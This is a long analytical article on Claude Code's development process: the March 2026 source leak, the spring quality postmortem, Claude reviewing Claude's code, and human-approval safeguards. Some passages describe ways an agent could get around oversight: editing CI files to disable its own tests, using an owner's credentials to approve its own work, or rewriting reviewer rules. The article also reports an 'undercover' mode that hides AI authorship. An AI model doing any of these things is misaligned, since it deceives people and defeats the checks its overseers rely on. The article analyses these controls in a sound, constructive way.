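The team's free use of Claude is a smaller advantage than it seems. Outside customers were spending $6 a day in 2025, or $120 over 20 working days, which is very little compared with an engineer's salary. A team that built 20 versions of every feature would pay more, but it could still save money if building them replaced weeks of meetings.

Wolff thought it helped that Claude Code was a terminal program with little visual design to maintain. The team also chose programming tools that Claude already handled well, according to *How Claude Code is built*, so a company with an old or unusual system should expect less help from Claude. But by March 2026 Claude Code had grown to more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*, and the team was still releasing new versions several times a week. A program evidently doesn't have to stay simple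 for a team to release it often, though starting with a simple one probably made the release system easier to build.

An audience member asked how a team in finance could try things out and unship them when the industry has so many compliance rules. Wolff said he hadn't thought about it in depth, but he would begin with internal tools, which are less subject to those rules, and use AI to speed up the industry's slow human processes.

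This is sensible, but it implies that the method may not suit the products a bank's customers use. If the invented team also needed a six-week compliance review for every release, its cycle would fall from 14 weeks to 7.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times instead of 5. Speeding up the review would then help more than any further improvement in coding or feedback. Internal tools are a better fit because their users are colleagues and the firm can withdraw a bad version quickly. Even there, a tool that miscalculates the firm's risk could do a lot of damage before anyone complained.

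### Does architecture or feedback decide the outcome?

Wolff said that architecture is "really what determines the outcome" of these projects, and shortly afterward he said that feedback becomes everything. The two statements are compatible if feedback is how a team finds a good architecture. That is roughly what happened with the shell, where the first design looked natural and it became clear only in use that it was too slow.

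Architecture also affects how quickly a team can respond to feedback. The engineers could repair the text input quickly because its code was in one place, and Wolff could remove SQLite in one step because he had kept that change separate. A team with badly tangled code may hear about a fault within minutes and still need weeks to fix it.

But "everything" is too strong, even for Wolff's own examples. Users complained about both the new shell and the database, and he kept one and removed the other. He had to judge for himself which design would be worth the trouble once it worked. The complaints about missing aliases also did not contain the idea of a snapshot.

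This matters more as the program grows. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team said in October 2026 that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. Engineers can't predict every effect of a change by thinking about it, so they rely more on feedback and on boundaries that limit how far a mistake can spread. Feedback is little help with faults that people don't notice. Anthropic's changelog for a later 2026 version lists a fix for a bug that could make Claude Code silently overwrite saved conversations after a change of directory. A user could lose a conversation this way without knowing there was anything to report.

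## The 2026 source code leak and quality failures in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's readable source code. Until then, outsiders could judge the product only by using it or by trying to read a compressed copy. Three weeks after the leak, Anthropic explained why the product had got worse for many users that spring.

### How the source code got out

Anthropic distributed Claude Code as minified JavaScript, which is code that a tool has made smaller by shortening names and removing comments. If the program crashes, the error message gives a position in the minified code, which is little help to an engineer. A source map is a debugging file that matches each position to the original code. Companies that keep their code private normally keep the source map private too.

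Version 2.1.88 included a source map. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found it on 31 March and posted about it on X. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the map pointed to a ZIP file of the complete source in Anthropic's online storage. According to Aras's *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source*, the map itself contained the source. Either way, anyone could read all of the program's roughly 512,000 lines, and copies spread across GitHub within hours.

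In Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny as saying that the release process had a few manual steps and the team got one wrong. He wanted to prevent a repeat by going faster, with "more automation & claude checking the results", rather than by adding process.

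Automation is the right fix for this fault. The build software produces source maps unless someone turns them off, and a short script could block the release of any package that contains one. The team had reason to write that script earlier, because InfoQ says versions from 2025 had reportedly shipped with source maps too. Wolff had told his audience to invest heavily in the release system, but his team's system still depended on someone remembering a step.

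He had also told them to make changes easy to reverse, but the leak could not be reversed. Anthropic withdrew the package and sent GitHub a takedown notice, which GitHub applied to a network of 8,100 repositories. The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to restore all but one repository and its 96 copies, according to *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). By then, programmers were rewriting the program in other languages.

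### The 3,167-line function

The most famous finding was in a file called `print.ts`. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* and *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* both report that the file has 5,594 lines, including a function that is 3,167 lines long and nested 12 levels deep. The claim that this function has 486 branch points is less certain. NineTwoThree gives 486 as an exact number, but *barely coded* gives "~486", taken from a discussion thread, and doesn't explain how the branch points were counted.

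A branch point is a place where the program chooses between two paths, for example "if the user pressed Ctrl-C, stop". The usual measure, cyclomatic complexity, is roughly the number of branch points plus one. Three yes-or-no choices in a row give a complexity of 4 but eight possible routes, and with hundreds of choices, nobody can test every route. Nesting is a separate difficulty, because to understand a line 12 levels deep, a reader has to keep in mind up to a dozen conditions or loops around it.

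The function also does many unrelated jobs, including running the agent, handling rate limits, logging in to Amazon's cloud service, installing plugins and switching models. Most engineers would split it up. Wolff's cursor class, by contrast, did one job and was easy to test. If Wolff is right about what helps Claude, this function should be hard for both Claude and people to work on.

These measures are weaker evidence of poor quality than the critics assumed. The function handles dozens of kinds of message, and each kind adds about one branch point, even if its code is two simple lines that an engineer can read separately. The function also contains 21 smaller functions, so its length overstates how tangled it is. It makes up about 0.6% of the code, and people who were looking for the worst parts picked it out. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* locates the main agent loop in a different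 file and finds the engineering there impressive, though it questions other choices.

The numbers also don't show who wrote the function. The leak contained the code as it stood on one day, without its change history, so Claude may have written the whole function, or Claude and several engineers may have built it up through dozens of additions. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on developing software with agents, therefore does not treat coverage of the leak as a measure of how much of the code AI wrote. For the same reason, the leak can't confirm or refute Wolff's 90% figure.

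### Other findings, and some mistakes

Several widely shared claims about the code are unfounded. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) reported 64,464 lines "with zero automated tests". But test files aren't part of the program that users install, so a source map of that program wouldn't normally include them. Wolff had described the team's tests at length, and Anthropic's later account of that spring's faults also mentions them.

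NineTwoThree gives 46,000, 29,000 and 25,000 lines for three other files. That adds up to 100,000 lines, far more than the 64,464 the same article gives for the core code. The three file figures are probably sizes in bytes.

NineTwoThree also accused the team of knowingly shipping a bug that wasted 250,000 requests to the model every day. The bug concerned compaction, in which Claude Code summarises an old conversation to make room for new messages. A comment in the code recorded that compaction had failed 50 or more times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and 3,272 times in one of them. However, the comment was there to explain a three-line fix that stops retrying after three failures. This looks more like Wolff's feedback loop, since the team measured a fault in real use and repaired it. Still, a limit on retries is an ordinary precaution that a careful engineer would have included from the start.

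Critics also laughed at a word list in Claude Code. The tool checks users' messages against a fixed list of swear words and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log a match as a sign of frustration, according to Scientific American. Checking a list takes far less computing power than asking a language model to judge the user's mood, and a team needs only a rough count to see whether complaints are rising.

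Claude Code has an "undercover" mode for when Anthropic's employees work on open source projects. In this mode, Claude is instructed not to mention that it is an AI and to leave out the line that would credit it as co-author. Estimates of AI's share of public code based on counting these credits will miss this work.

### Three causes of the spring decline

Users had been complaining since early March that Claude Code had become less intelligent, more forgetful or quicker to exhaust their usage limits. On 23 April 2026 Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it attributed the problems to three separate changes to Claude Code and said that the API was not affected.

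| Change | Reached users | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits on Claude's messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

**Reasoning effort.** The team deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In the team's evals, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. A message inside the program told users about the change, but they soon reported that Claude seemed less intelligent. The team made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the team took almost five weeks to change it back.

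So the evals had detected the loss, but the team misjudged how much it would matter. A small average loss can hide a large loss on some tasks. Suppose 90 of 100 test tasks are easy and unaffected, while success on the 10 hard ones falls from 60% to 30%. The overall score drops by only 3 points, but a user who mainly brings Claude hard problems would see it fail nearly twice as often.

**The forgetting bug.** Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can later see why it made a change. Suppose Claude is correcting a date on a login page. It sees that the billing page depends on the shared date function, so it leaves that function alone and edits only the login page. When a user had been away for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make the conversation cheaper to resume, and keep all later reasoning.

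The bug made the program clear Claude's earlier reasoning again on every turn and keep only the latest block. After the break, Claude might rediscover the billing problem, lose that reasoning one turn later, and then change the shared function when the user asked for a tidier solution. The conversation still showed what Claude had done, but not why. The constant clearing also stopped the program from reusing stored copies of the conversation, which increased the costs the change was meant to reduce. Anthropic believes this is why some people's usage limits ran out early.

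This bug got past human and automated reviewers, two kinds of tests and the staff's own use of the product. A test could have caught it only by simulating a session that sat idle for an hour and then continued for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to detect. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude's thinking was displayed and happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

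Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write at length, so the team added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evals showed no harm. The source code that leaked on 31 March already included similar limits for Anthropic's employees. The team ran a broader set of evals only during the investigation, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

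It isn't surprising that the staff hadn't noticed. If the drop was three percentage points, an engineer who gave Claude 20 tasks a day would have seen about three extra failures in a working week, and could easily have blamed them on harder tasks. It would also be hard to tell the drop from chance with a small eval.

### What fast feedback missed

Wolff had told his audience five months earlier that the next gains would come partly from evals that could detect small effects. The harm that the word limits did to his team's users showed that he was right. The other two causes are harder to reconcile with his argument, because feedback came quickly and the team still took weeks to act on it.

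Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March, but says they were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The team's own pace made this harder, as Claude Code advanced 28 version numbers, from 2.1.88 to 2.1.116, between 31 March and 20 April. A user who complained on 1 April might have been affected by the lower effort setting, the forgetting bug, both or neither. Running many experiments at once helps a team learn faster only if it can tell which one caused a result, and here one experiment hid the damage done by another change.

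Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, made better progress by analysing saved logs. On 2 April she reported on GitHub that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says she analysed 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude was reasoning less and increasingly making edits before researching the problem. A team can measure this kind of change without judging whether each task succeeded. For example, it can count how many files Claude reads before it changes one, and investigate if the number falls.

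The symptoms she reported closely match the causes that Anthropic identified, but the dates don't. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she blamed updates from February, while the earliest cause in Anthropic's postmortem dates from 4 March. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, so she may have been seeing the effects of a new model, or there may have been a fourth problem.

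Dogfooding failed to catch the quality problems partly because staff were using a different version of Claude Code. The leaked source shows that, for employees, it switched on extra tools, gave Claude different instructions and, for larger changes, started a second agent that tested the first one's work by trying to break it. Employees with this help would probably have noticed fewer of the problems than customers did.

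Anthropic promised several changes in response:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evals for each model, and the team will test the effect of individual lines by removing them.
- Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will have a trial period and reach users gradually.
- The automated code reviewer will be able to read related repositories. When the team tested it again on the faulty pull requests with that extra code, Opus 4.7 found the forgetting bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

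The gradual releases may help the most, because the team can compare users who have a change with users who don't. If 10% have it and 90% don't during the same week, ordinary swings in mood or workload should affect both groups about equally. Releasing gradually slows each release down. The team added process three weeks after Cherny had argued against doing so, although much of it can run automatically.

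The promises didn't satisfy everyone. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers needed information while the problem was happening, not seven weeks after it began. During that time, many users assumed they were doing something wrong, and people who blame themselves are less likely to send the feedback the team relies on.

### Is Claude's code as good as human code?

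Neither incident shows whether Claude's code is good overall. The leak exposed some ugly code by unknown authors, and two of the three problems in the spring were a product decision and a line of instructions. Anthropic and its critics have offered other evidence.

In *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic Institute splits good code into code that works and code that another engineer can understand and build on. As evidence that Claude's code works, it reports how often Claude Code sessions at Anthropic succeed without the user correcting the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A rise that large is hard to dismiss, but a Claude model decides which sessions count as successes, and the types of task people bring to Claude change over time.

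The evidence for the second is much thinner. The Institute says many staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code at Anthropic in late 2025 and is roughly equal now, but that staff don't all agree. In a highlighted sentence on the same page, it presents the comparison as fact. The Institute doesn't say how many people it asked or describe a blind test, in which engineers would rate code without knowing who wrote it. The opinion of skilled engineers who work with the code every day is some evidence, but they may be biased because their employer sells the tool.

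Wolff gave his talk in late 2025, the period the admission covers. By the company's later account, the 90% of production code he attributed to Claude was probably somewhat worse than what the company's engineers would have written.

Armin Ronacher, the programmer who created the Flask web framework, thinks things have been getting worse since then. In *The Coming Loop*, published in June 2026, he complains that models write code that is "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning". Suppose a shop's program crashes because one saved order has no price. A model will often change the order page to show zero when the price is missing. Ronacher would rather the program rejected orders without a price before saving them, so that the problem can't arise anywhere. With the model's fix, the invoice page and the sales report still have to handle the bad order, and each may get its own workaround.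 If an agent works through many rounds unsupervised, these patches pile up, and the program becomes harder to understand while looking more robust.

He blames this mainly on how people now use the models. Claude Code with Fable can work for 30 minutes or more without interruption, whereas in autumn 2025 a person would have stepped in much more often. His evidence is his own experience, without counts or side-by-side examples, and he says he is judging by his own taste. He is also involved with another agent harness, Pi. He does say that unsupervised loops already work astonishingly well for translating a program into another language, speeding it up or looking for security holes.

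Ronacher and the Institute could both be right. He compares unsupervised code from 2026 with closely supervised code from 2025, while the Institute compares Claude's code with code by Anthropic's engineers. Models may have improved while people checked them less. The Institute's success rate also can't detect the fault that worries him most, since the order page would stop crashing, the user would be satisfied and the session would count as a success. Falling revert rates wouldn't rule out the fault either, because teams rarely revert a clumsy change that works. A better test would measure how long engineers and agents take to modify Claude's code a year later, compared with similar code by people.

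*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), an independent security study, compared code by Claude and by people on 600 tasks and found vulnerabilities in 30.2% of Claude's solutions and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was widest in Python, at 28.0% against 15.5%. In C the rates were 46.5% and 40.0%, a borderline statistically significant difference, and in Java the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. These results support the critics, but the researchers chose tasks on which earlier models had failed, so the gap on everyday work may well be smaller. They also didn't test TypeScript, the language Claude Code is written in.

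## Reviewing code that Claude writes

Code review is the traditional way to catch such faults before they reach users. Another engineer reads a proposed change and comments on it before approving it. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the pull request, which GitHub introduced in 2008, made developers accountable for what they merged by building in a second developer's approval.

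In the Claude Code team's account of its own process, Wang says review is meant both to find problems before a release and to spread knowledge of the code. An engineer who reads a colleague's change to the installer may spot a bug, and she also learns enough about the installer to repair it when the colleague is on holiday.

Review was often slow even when people wrote the code. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports that the company's median wait for a first review was often hours. But reviewers could roughly keep up. *Agentic Code Review* (2026), by the software engineer Addy Osmani, argues that this was because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it.

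Agents write code faster than anyone can read it. Suppose 12 engineers each open five pull requests a day, and a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing each one. That adds up to 20 hours of review a day, or an hour and 40 minutes per engineer. If the number of pull requests doubles, each engineer spends more than three hours a day reviewing.

Many teams seem to have responded by reading less. Osmani cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, published in March 2026. As teams used more AI, the median review took 5.4 times as long, and merges with no review rose by 31%. Faros sells products in this market, as Osmani points out, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

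### The automated reviewer of March 2026

Anthropic's code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and reviewers were only skimming many pull requests, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). On 9 March it released an automated reviewer that it already ran on nearly all of its own pull requests. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The reviewer then posts a summary and comments on specific lines. The average review took about 20 minutes.

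After Anthropic began using the reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This increase doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer prevented, since a careful human may read a good change and have nothing to say. Anthropic also reported that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is impressive, but the true error rate may be higher because engineers may ignore a mistaken comment without marking it.

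The reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and at least one issue in 84% of them. In those with under 50 changed lines, it found an average of 0.5 issues, and at least one in 31%. It therefore found more issues per line in small changes, with over one per 100 lines compared with fewer than 0.75 in large ones. It also caught a one-line change that would have broken the login checks of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it on their own.

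InfoQ (2026) reported that each review cost $15–25 on average, which some early commenters thought was too much for small teams. Reviews for an engineer who opened five pull requests a day would cost $75–125 a day, many times the $6 a day that customers were spending on Claude Code itself in 2025.

Anthropic also found that a Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because the company's engineers had missed these bugs. But the other two-thirds would still have reached users, and a test on old code can't show whether a busy engineer would have acted on a correct comment.

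In March a person still had to approve every pull request. By July the team had dropped this rule for some parts of Claude Code. Wu told Willison that the team had spent more than six months building trust in the reviewer, and had stopped requiring human review of changes to files where the reviewer was catching "100% of the issues". That figure covers only the issues that somebody eventually noticed. The core of the product, including the system prompt, still had code owners, engineers who had to approve any change to their part.

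### The path of a change in October 2026

The team published its full process on 15 October 2026. The team no longer treated "did a human read the code?" as the main test of a change. Wang calls that question an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check is most likely to catch it.

| Stage | What happens | What can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change | Claude corrects what it finds |
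| CI | Servers build the program and test it on several platforms | Any failure blocks the merge |
| Claude's code review | Some agents hunt for bugs and others vote on the findings | An open finding blocks the merge |
| Security review | Claude makes a separate pass for security faults | An open finding blocks the merge |
| Approval | A classifier requires zero, one or two people | A missing approval blocks the merge |
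| Merge queue | Servers repeat the checks on the latest shared code | Any failure blocks the merge |
| Release | Employees use the change first, then customers in stages | Engineers turn off a flag or revert the change |

Before the pull request, a second agent reviews the change with a fresh context, so it doesn't see the first agent's conversation. If the first agent assumed early on that an order always has a price, everything it wrote afterwards may depend on that. An agent that sees only the change is more likely to check what happens when the price is missing.

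The tests matter more here than either agent's opinion. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends end-to-end tests above all. These run the real program as a user would, for example by putting an item in a shopping cart and paying for it. He also recommends property tests, which might have exposed the End key fault in Claude Code's text input before a user did. The programmer states a rule, such as "after End, no text remains to the right of the cursor", and a library checks it against thousands of generated inputs, which aren't limited to cases the coding agent anticipated. If the library draws on all of Unicode, some of those inputs will contain the separately stored accents that caused the fault.

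For rewrites, Osmani suggests differential tests, which give the old and new programs the same input and compare the results. He warns that when tests fail at random, agents learn to rerun them instead of changing the code.

The agents that vote on a finding don't look for bugs themselves, so voting can remove false alarms but can't recover a bug missed by all the agents that do. The team turns each past incident into an eval case to check whether the reviewer is improving. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, the team drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise the score. This should stop the reviewer from missing the same bug twice, though a good score on old incidents is weaker evidence that it will catch new kinds of fault.

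The team's rules for its own code are stricter than the product's default settings for customers. The version Anthropic sells does not block merges by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, and customers who want blocking have to set it up in their own CI.

**Human approval.** The classifier judges a change's risk regardless of who wrote it. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on InfoQ's coverage, reports that documentation changes need no human approval and high-risk changes need approval from two people. According to paddo, human approval is always required for some files, including the code for billing, the automatic updater and the CI configuration. An agent's approval never counts as human approval, paddo reports.

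These exceptions make sense because a billing fault can charge customers the wrong amount, a broken updater may be unable to download its own fix, and an agent that could change the CI files unsupervised could switch off the tests that check its work.

In an earlier commentary, *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, claudenews (2026) doubted that a classifier should ignore who wrote a change. An engineer's familiarity with a part of the program usually matters, and a change that looks small may depend on fragile old code. The objection is fair, but a rule based on the author would be hard to apply when Claude writes nearly all the code.

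A **merge queue** can catch changes that pass every test separately but break the program together. Suppose one engineer renames a function from `save` to `store`, while another adds code that calls `save`. If the rename merges first, the other change calls a function that no longer exists. Before merging that change, the queue applies it to the latest shared code and reruns the checks, which fail.

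**Release and rollback.** New code starts behind a feature flag, and Anthropic's employees use it first. Customers on the "latest" release channel then get it before those on the "stable" channel. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, revert the change or release a fix, though none of these would have undone the March leak.

### Fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, according to Wang, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Merges across the whole company were growing even faster.

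The result is good, but it doesn't necessarily mean that fewer bad changes got through. If the team had merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50, then doubling the merges and cutting the share reverted by 40% would give 2,000 merges and 60 reverts in September. With twice as many merges, the number of reverts falls only if the share reverted falls by more than half.

A revert rate also leaves out several kinds of failure:

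- If engineers turn off a flag or release a correction, the faulty change may never count as reverted.
- Some faults take a long time to recognise, as the team found that spring. By mid-October, users had had much less time to find faults in September's changes than in June's, so the comparison is fair only if the team counted reverts within a fixed period after each merge.
- If engineers split their work into smaller pull requests, the number of merges rises and each one has less in it to go wrong.

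The figures also don't show that the review process caused the improvement. claudenews suggests that the team may have got better at choosing low-risk work for agents, or that flags may have contained failures before they became obvious. The team was also starting to use Fable 5 that summer, and a better model may have written better code. The team does track incidents and the time people spend on review, to notice whether it has only moved work from reading code to repairing it.

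The software hosting company Vercel uses a classifier to pick out low-risk pull requests, and it compared those merged with and without human review. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the company reverted none of the 671 merged without human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. The difference could easily be chance, and with so few reverts the experiment couldn't detect a small effect. Still, the result supports the Claude Code team's decision to let some changes through without human review. It doesn't apply to riskier changes, which people still reviewed.

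### Fifty rounds overnight

InfoQ reported that one pull request on the Claude Code team went through more than 50 rounds of review in a single night. In each round, an agent would have responded to the latest comments and the reviewer would have read the result. At the prices customers paid in March, 50 reviews would have cost $750–1,250.

Such a loop can continue even if every comment is correct. Suppose the reviewer finds that a refund fails when the payment company is slow to answer, so the agent makes the program try again. The reviewer then notices that a customer could be refunded twice, so the agent adds a record of completed refunds. Saving that record can also fail, so the agent has to handle that too, and the reviews continue. A person would probably have stopped after a few rounds and looked for a simpler design.

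According to paddo, the team now makes the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change. The limit is sensible because by then the problem is more likely to be in the approach than in any one line. paddo had no such limit and ran into the same problem on one large pull request, where every round turned up more refund bugs, some of which may have come from the previous round's corrections.

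InfoQ also reported that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that existed before the change. This can be useful. On a customer's project, Anthropic's reviewer found that an old bug next to the new code was silently erasing stored encryption keys. But if the reviewer reports every old bug near a change, an engineer who meant to correct one line may have to repair the whole file before merging. The product therefore counts older bugs separately from new ones.

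### When every reviewer is Claude

People objected as soon as Anthropic released the reviewer. One user complained that if Claude both writes and reviews the code, the process "does not even meet minimum safety standard", according to InfoQ. The October process has more layers of review, but the hunters, the verifiers and the security reviewer are all Claude. paddo argues that their votes aren't independent, because copies of one model share its blind spots.

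Suppose five reviewers each miss 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given bug is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all miss the same bugs, the chance is 20%, the same as with one reviewer.

| Overlap between the reviewers' misses | Bugs that all five miss |
|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0.03% |
| Half of each reviewer's misses are common to all | 10% |
| Complete | 20% |

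In the middle row, 10 of every 100 bugs are ones that no Claude reviewer would find, however many were added. At least one of the five reviewers almost always catches each of the other 90. Adding a different model that missed only two of the 10 would reduce the share of bugs that every reviewer misses from 10% to 2%.

These figures apply to the hunters. A verifier can mistakenly reject a real bug that a hunter has found. If five verifiers each do this 20% of the time and the majority decides, they would together reject about 6% of real bugs if their mistakes were independent and 20% if their mistakes were identical.

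Claude's place between these extremes is unknown. paddo has some evidence that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. When Claude Opus attempted one change from a real project four times, it failed the same two tests each time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon always passed them. On another change, models from every company tested failed. But the models were writing code, not reviewing it, and a model may notice a mistake in review that it would have made itself.

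paddo also keeps a log of reviews in which a second company's model reads a change after Claude has reviewed it. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, there were 51 such reviews. In 45 of them the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The serious bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a fault that let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

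paddo calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark", for several reasons:

- Claude had reviewed the code at medium effort, so a more thorough Claude review might have found some of the bugs.
- Some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude never had a chance to see certain bugs.
- The 44 serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one large pull request supplied 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug.
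- A small AI model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only checked a sample.

The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude. Any careful reviewer may find something an earlier one missed. A fairer test would give the same unchanged code to a second Claude and to another company's model, at the same cost, and count the confirmed bugs each added. The April postmortem suggests that even a newer Claude can help, since Opus 4.7 found the forgetting bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

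Still, the log is enough to justify trying a second model. Running one costs little compared with a serious billing or security fault, and the Claude Code team could measure the benefit with the incident evals it already has. Nothing in the team's October post suggests it has tried this. Anthropic may be reluctant to show its code to a competitor's model, or to publicize that its own reviewer needs help from one.

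The objection is weaker against the process as a whole, because compilers, tests, and the employees and customers who use the program can catch mistakes that Claude misses. But Claude writes many of the tests, and users find faults only after the code is merged. When the classifier doesn't require human approval, Claude may make every judgment about the code before the merge.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

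Automated review helps find problems, but it does much less to teach engineers how the code works. An engineer doesn't learn how the installer works when Claude reviews a change to it. The team is surprisingly willing to accept this. It says nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code and adds, "we don't think anyone needs to", as quoted by claudenews. Engineers ask Claude to explain a part of the program when they need it. According to Anthropic's account of a talk by Fiona Fung, the director of engineering for Claude Code, engineers should ask Claude first, where they once looked for the person who wrote the code.

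Taken literally, the claim that nobody needs a complete mental model of the code is reasonable. No one can remember 512,000 lines, and engineers on large programs have always relied on colleagues for the parts they don't know. claudenews replies that people can usually get by without a complete model, but that this doesn't mean nobody needs one. In practice, it matters whether somebody understands each important part and how the parts affect each other.

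In *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026), an engineer at the software testing company mabl argues that writing code by hand forces a person to form a picture of how it works, whereas an agent's change may pass its tests and merge without anyone forming one. The engineer says reviewers then approve changes they can't really evaluate, and when the code breaks, its supposed owner has nothing to start from. An Anthropic employee similarly wrote in *When AI builds itself* that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

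Claude can often supply the missing explanation, probably faster than a colleague could. But an engineer who doesn't already understand the code can't easily tell when the explanation is wrong. claudenews mentions a case in which a model gave a tidy but incorrect reason for closing a user's bug report, and the error affected users. If the same model writes, explains and reviews the code, it could make a mistaken assumption when writing and fail to catch it in the other two steps.

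InfoQ reports that the team says it still lacks one control, but InfoQ's summary doesn't name it. claudenews complains that the team has no clear way to detect when Claude is confidently wrong, which would count as a missing control.

Some engineers would use the time saved on coding to understand their systems better. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, suggests that review may be a bottleneck because the work matters. Team members have to know what is changing, discuss their plans and ask for each other's views. *The Greenfield Privilege* adds that reviewers teach less experienced colleagues, and that calls to abolish review tend to come from people on new projects where nobody is teaching anyone, or from companies selling a replacement. It cites an OpenAI team that goes further than Anthropic's by having Codex write and merge all the code, which people look at afterwards,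 if at all.

A team could test who is right by recording how long it takes to diagnose serious faults and whether Claude's first explanation was correct. If diagnosis stays quick as the program grows, on-demand explanations are probably good enough. A falling revert rate isn't enough evidence, because a team may revert a change without understanding why it failed.

### What people still decide

Wang says the team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author. An engineer could therefore ask Claude for a change, look at the result and merge it without a colleague reading the code. The engineer remains responsible, under the rule "You land it, you own it". Fung still wants specialists to review security-sensitive code, lawyers to judge legal risk, and product managers and designers to judge whether a feature is good.

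Anthropic has begun to sell much of this process. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, November 2026) introduced the command `/ship`. Claude opens a pull request, reviews it and corrects the findings it considers valid. It then monitors the request for up to seven days and deals with failed tests, conflicting changes and reviewers' comments. A related feature in beta, Claude Approvals, applies to the decision to merge, under rules the team sets. In March, Anthropic had said of its reviewer that approving a pull request was "still a human call".

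`/ship` won't commit changes to files that contain rules for Claude or its reviewer, so an engineer has to commit them by hand. Otherwise, an agent whose change kept failing review could edit those rules to make the review easier to pass.

For customers who want a person to approve every merge, Anthropic recommends making a human the code owner of every file and keeping those owners' credentials away from agents. An agent with an owner's login could approve its own work, and the record would show a human approval. New commits should also cancel earlier approvals. Otherwise, an agent could add code that nobody had seen after a person approved a harmless first version.

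These settings can guarantee that a person clicked the button, but not that they understood the change. During Vercel's experiment, one rollback involved an incident. The classifier had correctly marked the change as high risk, and a human had reviewed, approved and merged it.

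## Replacing Git at Anthropic as merges grew more than tenfold

After a change passes review, it still has to be merged into the shared code, and in 2026 Anthropic's systems had trouble handling that step. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that its main repository had replaced Git, the standard tool for storing and sharing code, with the company's own system, Scion. According to the announcement, engineers and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day by September. Claude Code has a separate repository, so these figures don't describe Wolff's team, but they do provide a test, at a much larger scale, of his advice to invest in the systems around the code.

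### What source control does

Source control keeps every version of a program's code and combines the work of people who change it at the same time. Google's book on software engineering says it is hard to imagine an organisation of more than a few people writing software without it. An engineer who finds a strange line can look up who last edited it (called "blame"), compare two versions or return to an older one. To work on the code, she needs a checkout, a copy of the files at one version. CI also needs one each time it runs tests.

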